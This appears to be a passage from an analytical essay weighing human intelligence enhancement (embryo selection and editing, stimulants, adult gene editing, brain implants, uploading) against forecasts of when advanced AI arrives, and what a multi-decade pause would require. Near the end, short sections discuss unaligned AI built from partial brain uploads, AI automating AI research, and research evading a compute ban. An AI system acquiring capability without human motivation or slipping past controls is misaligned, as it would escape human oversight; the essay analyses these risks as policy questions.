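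Intelligence is much harder to edit than a disease caused by one gene. In the model with 10,000 variants, raising an average embryo's score by 10 SDs would take about 700 edits. Even if each edit had only a 1-in-500 chance of causing an unwanted change, there would be a 76% chance of at least one. Many such changes would be harmless, and an editor could make fewer edits by starting with the variants that have the largest effects. But the markers are a bigger problem for editing than for selection. A clinic can choose an embryo using a marker that is only near the variant affecting intelligence, but editing that marker does nothing. Geneticists usually don't know which of several neighbouring variants has the effect.

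Several startups are working on embryo editing anyway. Preventive and Origin Genomics say they want to prevent disease, while Bootstrap Bio also openly promotes editing for intelligence. Origin's predecessor, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Max Berry, who co-founded another biotech company, told a Berkeley conference in June 2025 that editing embryos makes sense only for enhancement, because couples can nearly always avoid a genetic disease by choosing among their embryos. He thought a well-funded group could implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, said the same month that the technology was three to five years from being ready. Three societies for gene and cell therapy expected research on its risks to take "much more than a decade".

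They were estimating different things. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, so a determined group can start a pregnancy long before anyone knows whether editing is safe. Amato and the societies were mainly discussing disease prevention, which might take a single edit. None of their estimates covers the hundreds of edits that strong enhancement would need. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* also discusses writing a whole genome from scratch, which would remove the limit on the number of changes, but predicts that this is decades away.

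### Beyond the range of living people

All these calculations assume that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up. Geneticists estimate those effects in ordinary people, few of whom are more than 3 SDs from the mean, and adding the effects together works fairly well in that range. A child at 7 SDs would have a combination of variants that nobody has ever had.

Some variants probably lower intelligence by damaging something, such as a protein that neurons need. Replacing these variants should keep helping until no damage is left. Others may raise intelligence by increasing something, such as brain tissue or connections between neurons, and further increases could eventually stop helping or do harm. Scientists don't know how much of the variation in intelligence comes from each kind.

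One reason for caution is what Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law: if a simple change would have made people cleverer without any drawback, natural selection should already have made it. He sees several limits to this argument. Natural selection is too weak to remove every slightly harmful variant. It also selects for the number of surviving descendants, while parents may care about other things. And some of the old drawbacks have gone, since a brain that burns more energy is no great burden to someone with plenty of food. These are good reasons to expect that some improvement is possible, but they don't establish whether it continues as far as 7 SDs.

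Farm animals show that selection can move a trait well outside its original range. Breeders have produced chickens that grow far larger and faster than their ancestors, though many of the birds have leg and heart problems. The critical essay on embryo selection points out that breeders can control the animals' environment and choose from far more fathers. They can also discard their failures, which nobody could do with children.

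The evidence on side effects in humans is mixed. In Herasight's sibling study, people with higher cognitive scores had better self-reported health and a lower risk of several diseases of the heart and metabolism. But the critical essay reports that variants linked to higher IQ overlap slightly with those linked to autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and anorexia (0.06), and that variants linked to more schooling overlap with those for bipolar disorder (0.28). By its estimate, choosing the best of ten embryos for education could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, for example from 1% to 1.4%. Herasight's researchers left education out of their score. Children with higher scores in their American sample had, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits, which is reassuring but not decisive because autistic traits in ordinary children are not the same as a diagnosis. The essay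 also mentions overlaps with personality, which could affect what enhanced people value.

A side effect too small to notice after one round could become serious after ten. Suppose that every SD of added intelligence also raised the underlying tendency to a mental illness by 0.1 SD, and that the illness affects 1% of people (both figures are invented). After a gain of half an SD, 1.1% of the children would have it. After 7 SDs, about 5% would. A clinic could reduce this danger by also selecting against the illness, but it would need a good score for the illness and would have to give up some of the gain in intelligence. It couldn't do this for harms that nobody had thought to measure.

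Mistakes in the score would build up in the same way. The essay describes a result from UK Biobank in which variants that seemed to raise cognitive ability in their carriers tended to be associated with lower ability in the carriers' children, through some route other than inheritance (a correlation of −0.59). The essay suggests that hidden biases in the studies may explain this, rather than genes having opposite effects in parents and children. Such biases could distort polygenic scores in ways that geneticists don't yet understand. A couple choosing once among ten embryos would lose a few points at most from such an error, but a laboratory running ten rounds of selection would repeat it ten times before the first child was old enough to take a test.

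## Enhancing adults and uploading brains

If time is short, the postponement strategy depends on methods that enhance adults or copies of their brains. A child born from an edited embryo in 2030 would be unlikely to be ready for research before the 2050s, while an adult enhanced in 2030 could use the added ability within a week. Adults can also consent to the risks, and a programme could choose volunteers who are already exceptional and interested in the questions.

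### Drugs

Some students and office workers already take prescription stimulants in the hope of thinking better, usually methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine or modafinil. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine raise the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, signaling chemicals in the brain that affect motivation and alertness. Modafinil's effects on the brain are less well understood.

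The gains on simple laboratory tests are small. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis of methylphenidate trials, in which Repantis and colleagues found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function, which includes planning and self-control. Some of what users notice may be greater enthusiasm for the task. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* describes work by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate made monotonous tasks, such as maths exercises, more interesting to students.

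In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested all three drugs on a task closer to real work. Forty people aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. Each time they took one of the drugs or a placebo, without knowing which, and then packed imaginary knapsacks. The aim was to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are a lamp (6 kg, worth $66) and two clocks (5 kg and $50 each). The lamp is worth most per kilo, but anyone who packs it can't add a clock, and gets $66 instead of $100. With more items, people have to search systematically.

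Participants solved about half the puzzles, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But participants tried harder on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, spending about 29 and 19 seconds longer on each puzzle, respectively, and moving items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Each move added less value, though, and their final knapsacks were worth slightly less than on placebo. The loss of quality was as large as if the puzzles had been 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. On modafinil, the increase in effort was not statistically significant, but quality still fell.

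People who packed most efficiently on placebo also tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the least efficient rose above it. Luck alone wouldn't produce this, because someone who did well on placebo partly by luck should do less well on another day, but still no worse than average. Bowman and colleagues trace the change to the first full knapsack people tried, which was closer to a random choice when they were on a drug.

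The trial was small and tested single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Regular users might adapt. But if the pattern holds, stimulants would help least the people such a programme would recruit.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen dismisses such drugs in one word, "weaksauce". The reason he gives when discussing magnetic brain stimulation also applies to drugs. People already think at their best on some days. A treatment that removes fatigue or distraction may give them more of those days, but it won't make them think better than they already do at their best.

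### Editing the cells of a grown brain

In late 2023 the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith proposed editing the brain cells of adults, because there might not be enough time for edited children to grow up. The tools would be much the same as for embryos, but they would have to edit many more cells.

Gene editors are harder to deliver to an adult brain than to an embryo, which scientists edit in a dish when it has only one cell or a few. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a barrier around its blood vessels keeps out most large molecules. Scientists usually pack an editor into a disabled virus or a tiny ball of fat. They would have to get these past the barrier or inject them directly into the brain, and then get them into a large share of the neurons. The viruses hold little cargo, and a patient's immune system may attack a second dose. Benson-Tilsen puts delivery first on his list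 of problems. GeneSmith's company has worked on making many edits at once, which embryo editing also requires.

Even if delivery worked, gene editing would benefit an adult much less than an embryo. Suppose the carrier reaches half of the neurons, and each edit succeeds in half of those (both figures are invented). On average, only a quarter of the intended changes would be made, and neighbouring cells would carry different sets of them. Some changes would also come too late to matter, because a variant that helps the brain grow before birth does nothing for a 40-year-old, and many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults. Benson-Tilsen adds that adults are past the periods in which children learn most easily, and have already accumulated damage.

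With the 700 edits and 1-in-500 error rate of the embryo example, the average edited neuron would carry 1.4 unwanted changes. If half of all neurons received the full set of edits, one brain would have about 60 billion unwanted changes. Most would be harmless or affect a single cell, since neurons hardly ever divide. But the brain's supporting cells do divide, and an editor that accidentally entered them could start a tumour.

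For these reasons Benson-Tilsen puts an "optimistic ceiling" on adult editing of 2 or 3 SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would leave an average person far short of his target, but a programme could start with the roughly 250,000 people already above 4 SDs, and a gain of 3 SDs would take them to 7. In the simple model with 10,000 variants, even these people would still have thousands of helpful edits left to make. So adult editing could reach the target if the ceiling is right and the effects still add up in an already unusual brain. The ceiling is a guess, though, and nobody has reported raising an adult's intelligence in this way.

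Benson-Tilsen also mentions a less laborious approach, in which a few signalling molecules, working like hormones, might switch on whole sets of genes and bring back a child's capacity to learn. He says he hasn't looked into it enough to know whether it makes sense.

### What patients do with brain implants

Brain interfaces have progressed faster than anything else on the list, if progress is measured by how much they help people with paralysis. Vance's *The Merge* describes Noland Arbaugh, who lost the use of his arms and legs in a swimming accident in 2016. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot built by Neuralink sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Arbaugh used to rely on a stick held in his mouth, but now he moves a cursor by intending to move it.

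Neuralink has since moved beyond cursor control. *420亿估值背后* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes a July 2026 company video in which a participant drives, turns and tilts an electric wheelchair by thought. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials for controlling a computer and robotic arm and for restoring speech, and a planned one for blindness. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the system in the speech trial uses the voice the patient had before falling ill.

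Other groups have also restored speech. Casey Harrell, who has the nerve disease ALS and had lost his voice, can talk for twelve hours at a stretch with an implant from the BrainGate research programme, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). In September 2026 Paradromics announced that the first person with its Connexus implant, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, had answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked with her grandchildren by phone. A month later the company received permission to recruit across the United States. Synchron threads its electrodes through a vein, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. Its patients have sent messages and operated computers at home, but the signal is much coarser.

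Speech decoding works because the patient's brain still forms the words and tries to speak them. When Harrell tries to say "water", his motor cortex produces roughly the activity that once moved his lips and tongue. Engineers show him sentences, record his brain activity as he tries to read them aloud, and train a program to match each recording to the words, which they already know. The implant then conveys a thought his brain has already formed, bypassing the broken connection to his muscles.

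To improve a philosopher's judgement, a computer would have to send signals back into the brain, and nobody knows which signals would turn a confused thought into a clear one. Benson-Tilsen thinks the fundamental obstacle to linking brains with computers is that programmers don't know how to write code whose output would be useful to a brain. A program that could supply the missing step in a hard argument would already be a capable AI, and the philosopher could read its answer on a screen without a brain link.

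Faster communication wouldn't help much either. Arbaugh gained a great deal because he could barely use a computer before. A healthy philosopher can already type sixty words a minute, but may need an afternoon to decide whether one sentence is true.

### Joining brain regions, or two brains

Benson-Tilsen prefers to connect neurons to other neurons. Electrodes would record activity in one part of the brain and send it by wire or radio to electrodes that stimulate another part. In childhood, neurons organise themselves into useful circuits without being programmed, and he hopes they would do so again if engineers gave them new links.

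He argues from anatomy that such links matter. White matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's. It uses a lot of energy and space, so evolution presumably favoured it because communication between distant regions makes people cleverer. Metal wires or optical fibres would be faster and thinner than the brain's own fibres.

He estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a large effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. The first figure is correct, though actual counts are much lower. Synchron's device has 16 electrodes, Harrell's implant 256, Connexus 421 and Neuralink's first implants 1,024. Experimental probes in animals record a few thousand neurons at once. Most of these electrodes are designed to record neural activity, but a link between brain regions must also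 stimulate neurons at the receiving end.

The figure of a million links is a guess. About 200 million fibres join the two halves of the brain. Surgeons have cut these fibres in some people with severe epilepsy, and the patients' verbal intelligence scores have mostly stayed about the same. It would be surprising if adding a million links did much when cutting 200 million affects scores so little. A supporter could reply that each half of the brain works well alone, and that new links between specialised regions might help more.

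In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that electrical recording went from a few hundred neurons at once to several thousand between 2008 and 2025. At that rate, going from a thousand electrodes to a million would take several decades. Electrodes also tend to kill more neurons than they record, which people can tolerate with a thousand electrodes but not with millions.

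Benson-Tilsen suggests that joining two people's brains might need a couple of orders of magnitude fewer connections, or roughly 10,000, and thinks this will probably be feasible soon. Two mathematicians with linked brains could exchange signals faster than they can talk, and might notice half-formed ideas that neither could put into words. But he isn't sure that they would become much better at philosophy. If they shared a wrong intuition, linking their brains might not correct it.

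### Living neurons as wires

Some companies hope to avoid the damage by using cells to make the connections. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which surgeons place laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the brain. Over several weeks, the neurons grow fibres into the tissue and form synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. The grafted cells glow when active, so a camera can read their activity, and a light can switch them on.

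Neuralink has tried this in mice. Eleven mice learned to raise and lower a tone with the activity of their grafted neurons, and as a group they beat chance by the third day of training. Sending information in was harder, and only three of seven mice learned to respond when light activated the graft. Science Corporation, a rival founded by two of the patent's inventors, loaded about 90,000 mouse neurons into a grid of tiny wells. About half the wells still held neurons after three weeks, and five of nine mice learned to report when the light was on. The company hopes to test a device in a person within 16 months.

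These experiments offer a plausible way past the limit on electrodes and are also relevant to neural transplantation. Benson-Tilsen imagines increasing a person's computing power by adding more than 100 million neurons to their brain, over a thousand times as many as Science Corporation put in a mouse. Scientists don't know how to grow neurons of high enough quality or arrange them usefully. The mice also learned only to detect a signal, which doesn't show that they became better at solving problems. If thinking depends more on communication between brain regions than on the number of neurons, as Benson-Tilsen's argument about white matter suggests, the extra cells might add little.

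### From a dead brain to a running model

Uploading would replace the biological brain with software. Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg laid out an engineering plan for it in their 2008 roadmap, when much of it was theoretical. Scientists would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, scan the slices, and use the images to reconstruct every neuron and connection. They would then build a mathematical model of how those neurons behave and run it on a computer, connected to a real or simulated body so that it could sense and act.

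Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so the person must be dead or willing to die. A diamond blade cuts slices tens of nanometres thick, an electron microscope photographs them, and software traces each neuron from slice to slice while people correct its mistakes. The finished map of connections is called a connectome. Scientists also need recordings of brain activity, which they can make only while the person is alive.

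Zanichelli and colleagues found large improvements in every stage since 2008. The cost of mapping a neuron, for example, fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But complete maps still exist only for very small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map of connections | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system | About half |
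| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | A tiny region, in some patients |

Mapping a human brain would be an enormous project. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and correcting the software's mistakes by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Better AI has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. But a human brain has about 2,800 times the volume of a mouse's, so at the same price and speed, imaging one would cost more than half a trillion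 dollars and take 28,000 microscopes a decade. Faster methods may change this. Expansion microscopy, for example, swells the tissue until fine detail is visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it can also show which molecules are present.

### Why a wiring map is not a working model

Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units, and a connectome (a map of neural connections) shows three synapses leading to it from another neuron. The neuron fires if each synapse delivers 4 units but not if each delivers 3, and the map is identical in both cases. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists what else a connectome leaves out, including how long signals take to cross a synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Connectomes also contain little information about neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave.

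Research on the roundworm suggests that mapping a brain's wiring may not quickly lead to a faithful emulation. Scientists published the worm's wiring in 1986, and it has only about 300 neurons. Forty years later, models reproduce some of its basic behaviours, but when Zanichelli and colleagues rated brain models on ten aspects of realism, they found no model of any animal that scored well on all ten.

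Rough models can still do surprisingly well. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fruit fly's brain, giving every neuron the same properties. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the signal spread through the network to the neurons that control feeding.

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Shiu is head of engineering, joined that model to a virtual body. In its demonstration, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and starts to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds, a program turns events in the virtual world into activity in the brain's sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response, and converts the activity of a few output neurons into movement. Separate software, which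 Eon trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The program uses only a few output neurons, whereas a real fly has over a thousand neurons carrying commands from its brain to its body. The model also mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, so a well-fed simulated fly and a starving one would react to sugar in the same way.

In March 2026, Eon's founders announced that they had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that some neuroscientists accused the company of gross misrepresentation, and the foundation Carboncopies called for agreed definitions and tests of success. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with an experiment, described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Her team attached a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and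 trained software to translate between them, and the fly still walked. Shiu partly agreed with the critics and said that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

Brunton's result shows that lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy if engineers have trained any part of the system to produce that behaviour. The biologist Benjamin Cowley suggests checking whether a randomly wired brain would do as well. The same problem would arise with copies of people. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write exactly as that person does, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentioned, it would probably invent one. They call this a simulation because it reproduces the person's outputs but not the processes that cause them. An emulation works by the same internal processes as the original, so it would recall the memory or report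 that it was gone. People who wanted an uploaded philosopher's opinion on a new question would need an emulation, and they couldn't tell from casual conversation whether they had one.

Newer maps have made the fly models more complete. Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (2026) presents a map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Amateurs soon used it to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault found that most of these demonstrations bypassed the hard part. The fly that played *Beat Saber*, for example, had learned one song and made little use of what it saw. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map, which suggests that local circuits throughout the fly's nervous system share control of its behaviour, so a brain without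 a body looks less complete.

Success with flies might also tell us less about humans than supporters of uploading hope. Mineault notes that fly brains are wired much alike and that the wiring determines most of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. The differences between two philosophers' brains may lie largely in details that a wiring map misses.

For mammals, computing power has advanced further than knowledge of the brain. GeekWire reported in November 2025 that Japanese and American scientists had simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built the simulation from databases of cell types and connections, and it couldn't rewire itself or respond to neuromodulators. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle said that running such a model "does not mean that such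 a model is complete or accurate".

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli and colleagues, web version) estimates that a human-scale model would need about 10 billion billion operations per second, more than twenty times the speed of the supercomputer Fugaku. Engineers could build a computer that fast, although moving data in and out of memory quickly enough would be difficult. The missing step is finding out how each neuron behaves. Nobody expects to record every neuron in a living human brain, so scientists hope to learn the rules that connect structure to behaviour in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both. They would then apply those rules to a map of a human brain.

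The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a young zebrafish, and "likely a few decades" for a human. The human estimate is later than many forecasts for AI that outperforms human researchers. Arkhipov and Shiu are both co-authors of Zanichelli, so these dates come from people with an interest in the field's success.

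Benson-Tilsen is more doubtful. He thinks scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second but know very little about processes that take more than five seconds, which people need for the kind of thinking that matters here. A model without these slower processes might finish a sentence convincingly but learn nothing from the conversation. Most recordings last minutes or hours, so they are poorly suited to studying changes that take weeks.

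### What a working upload would gain

A faithful copy of a philosopher would be no wiser than the original, but it would have the advantages of being software. At 100 times normal speed, it could do ten years' thinking in about five weeks. If Benson-Tilsen is right that today's philosophers are merely too slow, a sped-up team could do 300 years' work in three years without anyone becoming more intelligent. Today's machines are far from this speed, and the mouse simulation ran 32 times slower than a living brain.

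Copying an uploaded brain would help with tasks that can be divided. A thousand copies of one philosopher could each follow a different branch of an argument and then compare results. But the copies would share every blind spot, so their agreement on a conclusion would be little more evidence for it than one copy's judgment.

The greatest gain from uploading might come from testing changes to the brain. Researchers could make two copies of an upload, strengthen certain connections in one, and give both the same hundred problems. If the altered copy did better, they could repeat the test from the same starting point to rule out luck. Nobody can run this experiment on biological people, who can't return to the state they were in before a treatment. Uploads might become strongly enhanced through many small changes tested this way. But each change could also alter what the upload cares about,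 and failed copies might suffer.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions another possible use of brain emulation, as a "ground truth" for human values. Engineers could let emulated people think for a long time and then ask them what they want, instead of guessing the answer.

### How half an upload could become an AI

Research on uploading might produce useful technology long before anyone could be uploaded. Suppose neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns from so little experience, but couldn't yet copy anyone's memories or character. A company could build that method of learning into a machine, give it more memory and data than any brain has, and ignore the rest of the project. The result would be a new kind of AI that learned like a human brain but had no human upbringing.

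Benson-Tilsen warns that partial success at uploading a brain could be a major advance towards AGI and extremely dangerous. An enhanced child's or adult's brain must still fit inside a skull, but software has no such limit. He also expects a partial copy to lack structures beneath the cortex that have a lot to do with what people want and fear. Their cells are more varied than the cortex's, so scientists would probably find them harder to model. The copy could then have much of a human's ability to learn but little of a human's motivation.

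Others see the same prospect as a benefit. Zanichelli and colleagues mention people who hope that AI with a brain-like design would be easier to align, and the Allen Institute expects such research to make AI learn more efficiently. The first hope seems reasonable for a complete emulation of a decent person, but much less so for a learning method copied from the brain and used on its own. More efficient learning would worry someone trying to hold AI back.

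Partial uploads may add little danger if AI companies carry on as they are, since those companies have made rapid progress without copying the brain. The risk is greater if supporters of postponement get the pause they want and enhancement is well funded, because laboratories could then continue AI research under the name of neuroscience.

Keep the Future Human proposed limiting training runs to 10^27 operations, which could also affect brain emulations. A human-scale emulation would use that many operations in about three years at normal speed, or in twelve days at 100 times normal speed. The limit applies to training a model, not running it, but an emulation that learns from experience does both at once. Regulators would have to restrict how long uploaded philosophers could think, or exempt them and find a way to distinguish them from AIs built from parts of such uploads.

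## Whether enhancement can come before the decisions are forced

An enhanced child born in 2032 would be eight years old in 2040. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is an even chance that AI will have brought full automation by then, and other forecasters expect it much sooner. Even if enhanced people could work out what an advanced AI should value, they would be too late if somebody had already built one that nobody could change.

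### How long each route would take

Someone has to develop a safe method, the enhanced people have to become researchers, and then they have to do the research.

The most hopeful estimate of the development time for the genetic route comes from a participant in the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026; HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). They think biologists could plausibly have a strong method in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion. This covers only the technical work, and they expect regulators and slow uptake to add to it. Another participant expects scientists to wait until a lightly modified generation has grown up with few problems before trying anything stronger. That would take about 50 years in all, which they admit is a wild guess.

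Benson-Tilsen allows at least 15 or 20 years for the children to grow up. A commenter on his *New cause area* says 20 to 25, which seems more realistic for questions that take years of study just to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for years or decades to do the research. Benson-Tilsen's model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) has ten stages of inquiry, which must be done in order and take two years each on average.

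Enhancing adults avoids the wait for children to grow up, but the methods could take longer to invent. In his *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon, Benson-Tilsen says that geneticists can learn from the many people already alive, whereas researchers testing a new brain treatment on a volunteer may wait a year for a single result. Volunteers also get better at intelligence tests with practice, and animal experiments can show little beyond whether a treatment is safe. He therefore expects adult enhancement to take decades unless somebody funds an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, in which case he would probably leave genetics to join it.

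He expects uploading to take longer than the genetic route, and the Allen Institute estimated that a human emulation was a few decades away. But once uploads existed, they might do the research at many times normal speed.

| Route | Developing the method | Becoming researchers | Doing the research | Answers, if work starts in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 5–30 years | 20–25 years | 5–20 years | 2057–2102 |
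| Adult methods | 10–40 years | 0–5 years | 5–20 years | 2042–2092 |
| Uploading | 30–60 years | None | 1–20 years | 2058–2107 |

The upper estimate of 30 years for developing a genetic method leaves time for a lightly modified generation to grow up first. The ranges for adult methods and uploading are rougher guesses, because nobody yet knows how to do either.

### When AI might arrive

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the best humans in the world without AI. The paper also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

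Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 below 4%.

These forecasts have changed quickly and may change again. The same group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had already moved the forecast for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. But the genetic route needs at least 30 years, so it would still be too late even if the forecasts were wrong by a decade.

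Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% when the two debated in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. They differ mainly over whether AI can keep finding better ways to do AI research with a fixed supply of chips and data, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that it can.

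Erdil's forecast leaves some chance that enhancement will come before AI. It gives AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040. If the yearly risk stays constant after 2029, the fastest adult programme, finishing in 2042, would have a little less than an even chance of finishing before AI arrives. The fastest genetic programme, finishing in 2057, would have about a one-in-four chance, and the slowest less than one in twenty. This calculation is rough because Erdil's two figures describe slightly different events.

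Without a long pause, genetic enhancement would probably come too late on Erdil's forecast and almost certainly too late on Lifland and colleagues'. Companies could use a superhuman AI researcher to build more powerful successors, though it wouldn't by itself settle what is valuable. Lifland and colleagues think these companies are not on track to align it.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose enhancement, acknowledge on If Anyone Builds It that it is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They think this would probably remain true even if medical technology developed with AI's help produced enhanced researchers early.

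### Whether it is still worth starting

Benson-Tilsen concedes in his *FAQ* that the genetic route is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. But he thinks no one should be more than 80% sure that it will. In his view, current AI systems got most of their abilities by copying skills that humans had already worked out and written down. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because writing code isn't what holds that research back.

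METR's estimate counts against the second argument, since it suggests AI is already speeding up AI progress as a whole. Benson-Tilsen could reply that the estimate measures progress on known approaches, while AGI still needs ideas nobody has had. That may be true, but it is a weak basis for planning on several more decades.

His other argument doesn't depend on AGI being far away. Suppose there is a 5% chance of AGI each year. AGI would then probably arrive within 14 years, but there would still be a 13% chance that it hadn't arrived after 40 years and an 8% chance after 50. If enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, their chance of doing so before AGI arrived would rise by 5 percentage points. With a 10% yearly chance of AGI, the gain would be about 1 point.

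In his more detailed model, which has ten stages of research, having the method ready in 5 years instead of 10 raises the plan's chance of success by 2.3 percentage points at the 5% yearly rate, but only to about one in ten. The model assumes that enhanced people would eventually solve alignment, so the real gain should be smaller.

People who expect AGI very soon needn't reject the argument. Someone might put 80% on AGI before 2030 and, if it hasn't come by then, 5% on each later year. Finishing in 40 years instead of 50 would still raise their chance of having enhancement before AGI by about 1.2 percentage points. The gain depends on how much probability they leave for the distant future. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each possible date for AGI by its likelihood and by how much difference people could make if it were correct.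 Benson-Tilsen thinks almost nothing would help if AGI were five years away, so he would rather prepare for later dates. This is a good argument for spending some money on enhancement, but it doesn't show that enhancement is likely to arrive in time.

AI could also shorten the wait by speeding up biotechnology, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Suppose the genetic route needs 10 years in the laboratory, 20 for the children to grow up and 20 for their research. If AI made the laboratory work five times faster, the total would fall from 50 years to 42. Methods for enhancing adults could gain more, because most of their delay comes from inventing the treatment, though doctors would still have to wait to see how each volunteer's brain responded. AI research has fewer of these biological delays, so general improvements in AI would probably shorten the time to AGI by a larger proportion. Narrow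 tools for biology might avoid this problem if companies could build them without making general AI more capable.

### What a pause of several decades would require

The fastest genetic programme would need a pause of about 30 years, and the slowest about 75. Other people propose much less. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues want all leading companies to pause and governments to then reach an international agreement. Erdil, whose forecast leaves more time for enhancement, thinks it is too early to pause at all.

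Governments would find some kinds of AI research much easier to stop than others. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which takes ideas that already work and tries them on a huge scale, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Red research needs big data centres, and inspectors can detect their chips and electricity use. People can do Blue research on ordinary computers and in conversation. He hopes a ban could stop Red research but expects Blue research to continue.

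Over several decades, Blue research could undermine the ban. If new ideas made training 30% more efficient every year (an illustrative rate), after 40 years a developer would need one 36,000th of the computing power to get the same result. Regulators would have to keep lowering the legal limit until it covered fairly ordinary machines, or police the research itself. The policy would also have to survive ten American presidential terms and apply in every country with capable engineers. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a global treaty.

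Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause also needs enhancement, because otherwise people have no plan for what happens when it ends. He compares pausing without such a plan to bailing water out of a boat without mending the hull, and he thinks enhancement is one of very few ways to mend it. If a pause will end on a fixed date, producing enhanced people a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. But ordinary researchers would make progress too. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* observes that if AGI came in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the world would have eight to eighteen more years of progress in science and philosophy.

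### What the delay would cost

If we wait, many people may also die whom a successful superintelligence could have saved by curing disease and ageing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, which would come to roughly 2.5 billion deaths over a 40-year pause.

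On these terms, people should accept very high risks. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence will either kill everyone at once or give everyone 1,000 years of healthy life (the figures are invented). Building it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 96%. Bostrom still finds that high risks are often worth taking when his models allow for people who care less about distant years, or who value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth.

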